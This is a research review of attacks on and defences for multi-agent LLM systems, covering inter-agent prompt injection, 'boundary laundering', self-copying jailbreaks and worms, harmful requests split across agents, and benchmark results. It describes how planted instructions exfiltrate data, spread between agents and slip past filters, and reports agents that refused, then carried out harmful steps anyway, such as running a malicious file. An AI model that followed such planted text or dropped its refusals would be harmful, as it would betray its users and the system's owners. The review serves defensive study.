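Filters on the user's input miss text that enters later. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system. In the research-agent experiments, dropping all user-written pages from the retrieved material blocked the attack but made the reports worse, and simple detectors didn't reliably find the planted text or its effects. Some defences monitor a team's whole sequence of work, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration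 Traces* (2026) describes those now in use as mostly improvised.

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, divides an agent between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out every step. The other reads untrusted material but can't use tools. Planted text can affect the information that passes through the program but can't add a step, a property called control-flow integrity.

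In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a team is safe if each of its agents has this protection. In their example, a user wants to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, but the applicant database contains a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the planted instruction as data, so their plans don't change. But the orchestrator then includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treats the request as coming from its user and adds a step that emails the data to the outside address.

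Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that if agents can pass a tool's output to each other, and at least one tool returns untrusted material, then some user request will let that material shape another agent's plan. Protecting every agent separately therefore can't guarantee control-flow integrity for the whole team.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, changes what one agent sends another:

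*agent(message) → agent(message, variables)*

The message contains instructions, and the software blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. That output must go into the variables, which the receiving agent's planner can use in its program without seeing their contents. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send Julie the supplied summary, which its planner would never read.

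The tests used MultiAgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each model. An attack counted as successful if the system carried out the planted task.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
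| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent. Going by the percentages, only about nine of 4,745 attacks still worked with that protection in place, all by boundary laundering. An attacker who knew about the gap could presumably exploit it more often, so the stronger guarantee may matter more than this small difference suggests.

The newest models resisted nearly all the attacks with no extra defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have broken every frontier model in a large public competition. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low rate may reflect limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

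The protection lowers task success. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered it by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step in response to something unexpected, an ability the attack on AutoGen relied on.

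Multi-CaMeL should stop a false error message from adding an instruction to run a file. It offers much less protection against a forged record, which can change the answer without changing the plan. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the parent agent continued without detecting the substitution. Those runs involved no attacker, but a planted record could exploit the same weakness.

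### Checking the action or the evidence

Another option is to accept that an agent may be fooled and check what it tries to do. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a researcher agent read documents, a validator approved actions and an executor carried them out. The executor could also require a signed approval and look up each action in a separate list of permissions.

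When Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a compromised version that forged approvals, these checks blocked every unsafe action, all of which went through without them. Once the attacker had the signing key, the signature failed but the permission list still worked. The design nearly guaranteed the list's success, because the list used the same labels that defined which of the 60 tasks were unsafe. A second list, written without those labels, agreed with them on every task, but the same researchers wrote it.

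They also planted a forged approval in a document. The validator never approved an unsafe task, even without the extra checks, but the forgery led it to block about half of the legitimate ones. Adding an agent that removed claims of earlier approval cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7.4%. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the permission list stopped them. All of the agents that used a language model ran on one open model, Gemma 4, so the trade-off between blocking unsafe tasks and allowing legitimate ones could be quite different with other models.

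A permission list works best when the harmful action is unusual for the system. A coding agent has to run files regularly, so a rule that allows this would also let it run a malicious file unless the rule also checks where the file came from. When the harm is a wrong answer, there may be no action for the list to block.

The most direct defence against false evidence is to let the final decision-maker see the original source. Wang and Mannby tested this in a simulated chain, where an attacker misled a worker and the worker reported to one of five aggregators. When the worker was wrong, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. The aggregators had only the report, so this result is little evidence of how easily they are misled. When they also received the source record, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were wrong as often as before.

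Wang and Mannby also tried simpler defences in a real harness, with 40 trials of each. The system made 15 errors with no defence, three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and one when a verifier was told that the store might be unreliable. These trials are too few to show that either defence is better than the other. Wang and Mannby don't report how often the verifier rejected a genuine correction, which is the mistake we'd expect it to make.

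## How a jailbreak spreads from one agent to many

A jailbreak can spread through a group of agents if a jailbroken agent's messages carry the input that jailbroke it. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed this with an altered image that passed between simulated agents until nearly all of them repeated a harmful sentence. Text that copies itself can spread too, and researchers have since reported this in agent software that people use. Harmful output alone spreads much less easily. In one test, a normal agent surrounded by five jailbroken ones wrote almost nothing harmful. Most of the detailed measurements come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence of what makes a jailbreak spread than of how fast it would spread today.

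### An image that agents pass on

Gu and colleagues' agents could process both text and images. Each had an assigned personality, a memory of its last three exchanges and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them up. The questioner picked an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer replied. Both remembered the exchange, but only the answerer added the image to its album, replacing the oldest one.

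For the attack, Gu and colleagues made small changes to an image's pixels, or to a thin border around it, until agents chose the image from their albums whatever they were looking for and produced a particular harmful sentence when they saw it. Each answerer then had the image in its own album and could pass it on. Such changes normally require an open model.

Most tests used 256 agents running on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a small open model from 2023, with the image starting in one agent's album. In the more varied of two chat settings, with a six-pixel border on the image, 81% of agents were producing the harmful sentence by round 16 and 98% by round 24. Images containing written instructions infected no agents, and neither did a text prompt urging agents to spread harmful content.

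The attack got past the model's safety training, because Gu and colleagues excluded sentences that had already drawn a harmful response from the model. But they counted only exact repetitions of the chosen sentence as successes. In one test, the sentence was a command that software could run, though it called a placeholder function that only printed a line. The attacker could therefore make many agents produce one chosen output, which is a narrower ability than getting them to help with any harmful request.

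Some weaker versions of the image also spread without causing much harm. When the border was four pixels wide, agents kept passing the image on, but in the failed runs many didn't produce the exact sentence. Some wrote something similar, so counting only exact matches probably missed some jailbreaks.

### When an infection dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with three probabilities. The first, *β*, is the probability that a questioner carrying the image passes it to an answerer that doesn't have it. The second, *γ*, is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round, and the third, *α*, is the probability that a carrier shows the harmful behaviour.

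Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image. In a random pair, the chance that the questioner has it and the answerer doesn't is *c(1 − c)*. There are half as many pairs as agents, so the share of agents that catch it in each round is *βc(1 − c)/2*. The share that lose it is *γc*. In a large group, this gives:

*dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc*

The share of agents that carry the image and behave harmfully is *p = αc*. Taking out a factor of *c* shows when the infection grows:

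*dc/dt = c × [(β/2)(1 − c) − γ]*

If *β* is no greater than *2γ*, the bracket is negative for every *c* above zero, so the infection dies out however many agents have it. If *β* is greater than *2γ*, a small infection grows until the bracket reaches zero, at *c = 1 − 2γ/β*. The 2 appears because a carrier asks the questions only half the time, which halves its chances to pass the image on.

Gu and colleagues use *β* = 0.8, *γ* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.95 as an illustration. If 10% of agents carry the image, another 3.6% of all agents catch it in the next round and 1% lose it, which leaves 12.6%. The infection keeps growing until 75% carry it, when gains and losses are both 7.5% per round. About 71% of all agents then behave harmfully.

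If agents forget faster, with *γ* = 0.5, the infection shrinks. Starting from the same 10%, 3.6% of all agents catch the image and 5% lose it, so the share falls to 8.6% and keeps falling. At the threshold of *γ* = 0.4, the infection also disappears, but very slowly. If half the agents had it at the start, about 2% would still have it after 100 rounds.

Starting from one carrier among *N* agents, the number of rounds needed to reach a share *c* is:

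*T = [2/(β − 2γ)] × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − cβ))]*

With the original values, the image would reach half the agents in about 47 rounds in a population of one million, and in about 70 rounds in a population of one billion. Multiplying the number of agents by a thousand adds only 23 rounds because the time grows with the logarithm of *N*.

The threshold gives defenders a target, but Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that met it. Cutting the album from ten images to two makes agents discard images sooner. In the tests with a six-pixel border, this only delayed the point at which 90% of agents were behaving harmfully, from about round 18 to round 23. Some later defences release a "cure" that spreads faster than the infection. According to *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), these cures make agents' replies more alike and suppress the symptoms without the agents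 really recovering.

The equation also assumes that agents meet at random. In a system like ChatDev, the programmer agent always receives messages from the same few agents, so a jailbreak can reach every agent quickly or stay confined to a few, depending on where it starts.

### Where the million agents come from

According to the paper's full title, a single image can jailbreak one million agents. Gu and colleagues simulated that many, but to reduce computation they put the image in the albums of 1,024 agents at the start. Almost all the agents were jailbroken before round 32. The caption of the paper's first chart and Gu and colleagues' online summary both describe the image as starting with one randomly chosen agent instead.

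This affects how fast the jailbreak spreads more than whether it spreads. In these chats, the number of carriers can grow by at most about half per round, so going from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 rounds even with perfect transmission. Starting from a single carrier would therefore take roughly 45 to 50 rounds, rather than the 27 to 31 the paper reports. When Gu and colleagues started from one agent in smaller groups, the infection still took over.

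A bigger limitation is that the agents all share one model. *Cowpox* (2025), a defence tested on the same kind of system, notes that this makes the system more vulnerable. Gu and colleagues also tried running half the agents on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, another open model. The image infected almost all the agents in both halves, but the researchers had adjusted it for both models. An attacker couldn't easily do that against a mixture of closed models.

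### Text that copies itself

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack that spreads through text, which an attacker can write without access to a model's weights. The attacker hides a prompt in an email, PDF or web page. The prompt tells the agent that reads it to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole prompt in its output, so that the next agent reads it too. The prompt can also give agents different jobs, so one agent might add customer records to the message and another that can run code might send them to the attacker.

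Lee and Tiwari tested a self-copying prompt on chains of agents in which the first read the document and the rest refined the answer. They compared it with a prompt that asked the first agent to pass on an instruction but didn't copy itself. When every agent could read the full conversation, the self-copying prompt was usually better at producing scams, malicious links and disinformation. Its success rate was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft with more than three agents, the simpler prompt did 8.48% better, perhaps because having to copy the prompt gave each agent more chances to make a mistake.

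Copying mattered most when agents could read only part of the history. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often than when agents could read the full history, but the prompt that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. In a shared conversation, such as an AutoGen group chat, later agents can read an earlier infected message directly, so the attack depends less on copying.

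The attack worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Among the self-copying attacks that failed, GPT-4o ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%. Attacks on GPT-3.5 usually failed because the model made mistakes, such as copying the prompt incompletely. Lee and Tiwari cite these percentages as evidence that GPT-4o is better at recognising attacks, but percentages of failed attacks don't show that it resisted more often. A weaker model may be safer here because it is worse at following the attacker's instructions.

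In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari had groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talk in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a group of 10 and about 11 turns in a group of 50. The time grew more slowly than the number of agents, roughly as Gu and colleagues' equation predicts.

Whether this infection survived depended on the agents' memory retrieval. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, selected partly by importance ratings from a model. GPT-4o gave the infectious prompt an average rating of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line asking for the top score, the average rose to 10 and the infection spread to every agent. A low rating works like a high *γ*, since agents soon stop retrieving the prompt. A developer could therefore slow an infection by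 preventing stored text from influencing its own rating.

Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. By itself, this cut the attack success rate by only 5%, which suggests that telling a model where text comes from doesn't stop it from following instructions in that text. The label helped much more when combined with other defences. Only 3% of attacks succeeded when it was used with an instruction never to alter the user's request, and none succeeded when it was used with a method that marks agents' text with a special symbol.

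That last result may not hold against other attacks. The symbol alone also blocked every attack at first, but 76% got through after Lee and Tiwari changed the infectious prompt to work around it. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might defeat labels too. They also didn't compare the attacks with direct requests for the same output, so it's unclear how often the infection made agents produce something they would otherwise have refused.

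### Which networks slow the spread?

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected six GPT-4o-mini agents in five patterns and made one of them spread false answers. Each agent answered a question, read the answers of the agents linked to it, and revised its own over ten rounds. The table shows the change in the five normal agents' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Agents linked to the attacker | Simple facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
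|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | −9.3 | +0.5 | −2.8 |
| Ring | 2 | −15.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Tree | 2 | −18.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Star | 5 | −28.2 | −10.6 | −2.0 |
| Everyone linked | 5 | −13.7 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The last row doesn't fit this conclusion, because the most connected network did better than the star on every set of questions and did best of all on mathematics.

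The attacker's position may explain the results better. The paper doesn't vary this position, but the centrality scores in its appendix match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. The second column of the table assumes these positions. The chain may have done well because its attacker could speak to only one agent. In the fully linked network, the attacker reached everyone, but each normal agent also heard from four other normal agents. A fair test would move the attacker within each pattern.

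In the star network, accuracy on simple facts fell from 74.9% with seven normal agents to 71.1% with nine. Yu and colleagues take this drop as a sign that larger systems can be less safe, but both figures are higher than the 66.8% reported for five in the main table.

False answers spread between agents, but openly harmful content hardly did. Yu and colleagues linked six GPT-3.5 agents to each other and jailbroke five of them using PsySafe's dark personality traits. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the jailbroken agents averaged 0.920 and the normal one scored 0.097. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreaks generally spread from agent to agent, since the normal agent read harmful messages from all its peers and didn't copy them.

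*NetSafe*'s results probably differ from those of *Agent Smith* and *Prompt Infection* because of what the agents passed on. In the earlier-named two, each message contained the jailbreak or injection itself. In *NetSafe*, it contained only the harmful result, which the next agent could recognise and reject. Yu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around this by having the jailbroken agents add a new jailbreak to their messages.

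### Safety instructions and false memories

A jailbreak can also spread without being copied exactly. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents built like AutoGPT. Once the agents had started their normal work, one received a message meant to trick the team into causing an explosion. The agents rarely repeated the message word for word, instead rewriting it as an urgent task or a safety notice for other agents, so a filter looking for the original text would miss most of the spread.

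Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence on every agent. The first was a general safety instruction in the system prompt. The second, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving a different malicious request and handling it well. In one, somebody had asked for the laboratory's microscope to be sent to an outside address. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents.

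They ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They separately tested whether agents would still follow six unusual but harmless instructions. The table gives the averages over the five models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
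| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Even with no defence, most attacks failed. The active vaccine was best at preventing explosions, but it beat the active instruction by only four simulations out of 180, so the two may be equally effective. The passive vaccine's advantage over no defence could also be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to 15 percentage points).

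The loss of cooperation is much clearer. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but they cut the share of harmless requests that agents followed from 91.7% to 26.1% (passive) and 16.7% (active). The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion on that model, and cooperation stayed at 91.7%. Peigné and colleagues' averages show a trade-off between security and cooperation only for the instructions, though they present it as general. A worked example of a refusal may show a model what to refuse more clearly than a general warning to be suspicious does.

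The effects varied a lot between models. The passive vaccine made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which avoided an explosion half the time with or without it. Both instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less safe, though 36 simulations are too few to be sure. Developers would therefore need to test a defence on the model they plan to use.

Both kinds of defence also reduced the spread. Compromised agents sent up to 2.8 fewer messages; the largest drop was for GPT-4 Turbo given the passive instruction. In one published run with active vaccines, the first agent believed the malicious message and forwarded it, but the others became suspicious and warned each other. Refusal spread through that team, much as it did in some PsySafe conversations.

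These tests probably make the defences look better than they are. Peigné and colleagues used 12 fairly simple attack messages and didn't redesign them to get past the vaccines. They also tested only one part of cooperation, whether agents followed odd instructions, and didn't measure whether a vaccinated team did its research as well as before.

### Spread in newer systems

Research from 2025 and 2026 reproduces self-copying attacks, though the evidence is better for current software than for the newest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the updated results for Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads between email assistants. An assistant stores an infected email, later retrieves it while writing a message, and copies the prompt into that message. After 20 steps, the attack still worked nearly 100% of the time with Claude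 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If every step was equally risky, the lower figure implies that about 98% of copies survived each step. But both models date from 2024, and the test used a controlled set of 2,000 emails.

*AgentWorm* (2026) attacked a widely deployed type of agent framework on isolated networks. A single message could infect an agent permanently, and the infection could then spread up to five more steps without help. One class of attack succeeded 82% of the time across all models tested. The infection weakened mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on, as GPT-3.5 often did in Lee and Tiwari's tests. More accurate models might therefore spread an infection further, if they accept it.

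*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that infections spread between production frameworks through files that agents save and later reread. Restarting an agent doesn't remove the infection from these files, so recovery is less likely. In his survey of 116 papers, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to the next.

Whether a jailbreak would keep spreading among the newest models depends on how often they follow planted instructions. In the MultiAgentDojo tests, Claude Fable 5 carried out only 1.5% of planted tasks with no extra defence. If a self-copying prompt succeeded no more often, each infected agent would have to reach about 67 others before the infection could grow. A team of six agents is too small for that, but an email assistant could reach that many. An attacker who designed the prompt for that model would probably succeed more than 1.5% of the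 time.

Developers can protect a system even if its models sometimes accept such prompts. In the *AgentWorm* experiments, the framework's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the system, stopped the attack completely. But almost none of the public configurations that the researchers examined had effective controls turned on.

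## How much of the weakness comes from having several agents

A model refuses less often once it has tools, even when it works alone. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4o attempted 12% of a set of harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% of nearly the same tasks with a web browser. Comparing a chat model with a multi-agent framework therefore mixes the effect of extra agents with the effects of tools and repeated steps, which can be large. Extra agents make it easier to divide a task so that the agent doing the harmful part lacks the context to identify that part's purpose, but an attacker can also divide a task for a single agent. None of the experiments below changes only the number of agents, though a few come close.

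### A chatbot with a browser

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful tasks, each with one version for a chatbot and one for a browser agent. For example, the chatbot had to write an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser agent had to write it to a particular address. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source framework, and mostly visited imitation websites. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had attempted the harmful behaviour.

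The table shows the browser agents' results. The first column of figures covers plain requests with no jailbreak. For the second column, people also reworded the requests that the agent had refused.

| Model behind the browser agent | Plain request | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% |
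| o1-preview | 13% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% |

The often-quoted rise from 12% to 74% comes from the model that did worst. Six of the eight models attempted at most a quarter of the plain requests, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 kept more of their chat refusals than the others did.

Part of the gap may come from the loop that runs the agent. In some logs, the model refused several times in a row and then acted anyway, because the software kept asking for the next action, up to a limit of ten steps. Suppose GPT-4o had a 12% chance of complying at each step and the steps were independent. The chance that it would comply at least once is:

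*1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72*

This means a browser agent could reach a rate as high as 74% without being any more likely than the chatbot to comply at each step. It doesn't explain the 74%, though, because real steps aren't independent.

Kumar and colleagues suggest two other causes: agents read much longer inputs than chatbots, and refusal training contains few examples of agents at work. They checked the first by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests. This raised the success rate only for Gemini, so length alone can't be the main cause. The second cause is plausible, but they didn't test it. (The work later appeared as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025).)

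### Adding the parts one at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o as a chatbot and added the parts of an OpenHands web agent step by step. They made each of ten harmful requests three times, so one attempt accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

| Set-up | Refused and stopped | Made a workable harmful plan | Completed the harmful task |
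|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 0% | – |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | – |
| Also chooses actions one at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | – |
| Also reads web pages and its own past actions (the full agent) | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The paper's headline figure of 46.6% is the share of attempts in which the full agent never refused, and it completed the harmful task in only a third of them. On real websites it refused outright much less often but nearly always failed at the task, apparently because the pages were too complicated.

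Chiang and colleagues say that putting the request in the system prompt significantly increases jailbreaks, but that step alone changed only two of 30 attempts. It seems to matter more when the agent also chooses its actions one at a time. Choosing actions this way made no difference when the request was only in the user's message, but cut outright refusals by 20 points when the request was also in the system prompt. Chiang and colleagues think models have had little safety training on requests in the system prompt. The instruction hierarchy, in which developers' instructions take priority over users', suggests another reason, since the software puts a user's request in the system prompt, where the model treats it as the developer's.

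The agent software also paraphrased each request before acting on it. Without this step, outright refusals rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, a difference of four attempts.

All of this happened with one agent, but CAMEL similarly puts a reworded task in both agents' system prompts. So we might expect CAMEL to refuse less than a chatbot even if its two agents had no influence on each other.

### Coding agents and refusals that don't last

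In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write malicious software, first directly and then inside an OpenHands coding agent. An attack succeeded if a judge model classified the code as harmful. The average success rate rose from about 31% to 45% with the agent, a 1.4-fold increase. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' separate ratios. Averaging the ratios gives a higher figure because it gives more weight to models that started low, such as Qwen3-235B, which rose from 11.25% to 26.25%.

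GPT-4.1's rate fell instead, from 34.14% in chat to 15.00% as an agent. It agreed to help in about 35% of the agent cases, but it often asked for clarification, which the automated test couldn't provide. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the agents' rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 80 requests but three of the seven chat rates don't, so some chat answers may be missing.

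The loop can undo a refusal. In the logs, the model refused, the software sent a scripted message telling it to continue, and the model then planned the work again as "educational" or demonstration code. Later steps turned fragments into a full program. A developer could prevent some of this by ending the task when the model refuses. When Saha and colleagues told the agent to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting, compliance fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points in four of five models.

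Other changes affected the success rate more than the agent did. Describing the malicious software without the obvious keywords raised the agents' average success rate from about 45% to 76%, although the two sets of requests weren't exact pairs. Asking GPT-4.1 to complete a partly written malicious file, instead of writing one from scratch, raised its success rate from 32% to 88%. With the same model, SWE-Agent, another single-agent framework, succeeded on 28.75% of the explicit requests, nearly twice the rate of OpenHands. Since two single-agent frameworks can differ this much, a difference between a chatbot and ChatDev is weak evidence about the effect of the number of agents.

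*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests a wider range of misuse, with 110 malicious tasks that each require two to eight tools. Many leading models carried out such tasks without a jailbreak. The scoring gives partial credit for completed steps, and each malicious task has a harmless counterpart, which helps distinguish a model that refuses from one that can't do the work. The tasks have no chat version, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much less often a model refuses as an agent than in chat.

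The exact figures from these experiments don't apply to the models of 2026, which Mia and colleagues report are better at resisting plain harmful requests. But the 2026 comparison of scientific agents mentioned earlier still found that the software around a model had a large effect, so at least some newer tests show an effect in the same direction.

### Harmful requests in harmless parts

Each agent in a framework receives part of a job, so a harmful request might get through if no part looks harmful. Srivastav and Zhang (2025), in *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, built a three-agent attack that works this way. One agent divides a harmful request into innocuous questions, another answers them, and a third combines the answers. All three ran on the same model, so the attack didn't depend on a weaker model. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified the output as breaking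 the rules.

The experiment used 520 requests on each of six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 9B. Direct requests succeeded 4% to 26% of the time, while the three-agent method succeeded 78% to 95% of the time. A well-known chat jailbreak, in which the model plays a character with no rules, succeeded about 75% of the time on average on the same models, compared with 90% for the three-agent method. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the chat jailbreak and the three-agent method tied at 92.69%.

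Srivastav and Zhang attribute the result to each agent seeing only part of the task. That's true of the agent that answers the questions, but the first agent has to read the harmful request to divide it, and the last one receives it along with the answers. Neither of these two refused very often. Models may be more willing to rewrite or summarise a harmful request than to answer it, in which case the low refusal rate would come from the kind of job rather than from missing information.

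Splitting a harmful request into parts may not require several agents either. Srivastav and Zhang cite *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024), which divided harmful questions across the turns of a conversation with a single model and reported an average success rate of 93.76% on five models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same idea to test individual agents. It split each of 253 harmful tasks into a sequence of three to nine subtasks and used three separate filter models to check whether each subtask looked harmless by itself.

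A task can also be split up without an attacker planning it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer for users whose instructions are harmless but whose files or web pages contain something dangerous. One model refused every instruction when it worked alone and almost none inside a multi-agent system. To find out why, the researchers combined the subtasks written by the system's orchestrator into one list and gave it to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the published example, the model followed the list and ran a malicious script.

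This is good evidence that the wording of the subtasks can hide the danger, whether or not another agent is present. But the first model's perfect refusal rate is a poor baseline, because that model also refused harmless instructions when it worked alone. It may not have noticed any danger.

### The attacker's tool and the attacker's target

Srivastav and Zhang's three agents work for the attacker, who writes their roles and wants their answer. In Triedman and colleagues' attacks on AutoGen, the system's owner wanted nothing harmful and would have been the victim. Papers often report both kinds of result as the weakness of multi-agent systems, but the two need different comparisons and different defences.

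When the attacker uses the system as a tool, the extra risk depends on how much more they can get from it than from the model alone. An attacker who can divide a request by hand may gain mostly speed, but that can still matter. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that agents built for offensive security get much of their power from the software around the model, and that the model often refuses the same task when asked directly. Defences inside the framework are little use here because the attacker can delete them. The model provider would have to connect requests that each look harmless.

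When the system is the target, it should be compared with a single agent that has the same tools and does the same job for the same user. The owner wants the defences to work and can restrict what each agent reads and does. Extra agents add a problem, because when one agent refuses a request, another may still carry it out. But Triedman and colleagues also describe an orchestrator that reasoned a file might be unsafe to run, practised on a harmless dummy file, and then ran the malicious one. Single coding agents have abandoned refusals in a similar way.

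### Tests of whole systems

Most agent security research still concerns single agents. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found that about half of the attacks were specific to agents, while about two in five either carried over unchanged from the underlying model or became stronger in an agent. They say messages between agents are largely understudied in benchmarks.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built one of the larger benchmarks for teams of agents. It has 100 harmless tasks and 250 adversarial cases, ten for each combination of five attacks and five fields, such as finance and healthcare. Each field has a team of four agents. The researchers ran the teams in three AutoGen configurations, on three OpenAI models and two Gemini models from before mid-2025. Triedman and colleagues also attacked two of the configurations, Magentic-One and Round-Robin. In the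 third, Swarm, each agent chooses which one goes next.

The most successful attack was impersonation, which worked 73% of the time. It adds a false claim of authority to the user's request. The other four attacks succeeded 27% to 67% of the time. Two of them insert malicious instructions into the user's request or into material that an agent reads. The other two secretly instruct some agents to collude or to contradict each other.

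Of the attacks in TAMAS, only collusion and contradiction require more than one agent. An attacker could try impersonation on any chatbot, and Meincke and colleagues found that claims of authority work there too. All three TAMAS configurations use four agents, so the benchmark compares ways of connecting a team but doesn't test whether a team is weaker than one agent. Its attacker is also unusually powerful and can change system prompts and add malicious tools.

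In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy attacked a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directs five agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of prompt injection, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran each kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and published the highest of the three success rates, so the averages probably overstate the success rate for any one model.

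| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor for unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

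Attacks through tool results succeeded most often, at 43%, and single agents read tool results too. Attacks through messages between agents came second, at 31%. Some of these message attacks begin with an agent that is already compromised, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the 31% includes the chance of compromising it. If it doesn't, an attack that entered through a tool result and then had to pass to a second agent would succeed only about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31, assuming the two steps are independent).

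Paul and Nandy state that this kind of failure can't occur in a system with one model. They didn't test a single agent with the same tools and documents, so the experiment can't show how much the other five agents contributed to the failure.

The defences worked well together, but some of their separate results are surprising. Signing messages cut the attack success rate from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a compromised agent could presumably still sign its own, so signing should stop forged messages more easily than harmful ones from a real team member. The signed record also lists where a message's contents came from, which may have helped. In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, by contrast, simply labelling the sender hardly reduced attacks.

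The filters look for instructions in material that should contain only data. They worked on tool results but made no difference to messages between agents, perhaps because agents legitimately give each other instructions, so a harmful one doesn't stand out. The filters also had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that applies to each message, a job with 15 messages would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Signing and filtering added about 0.2 seconds to a job of nearly five seconds.

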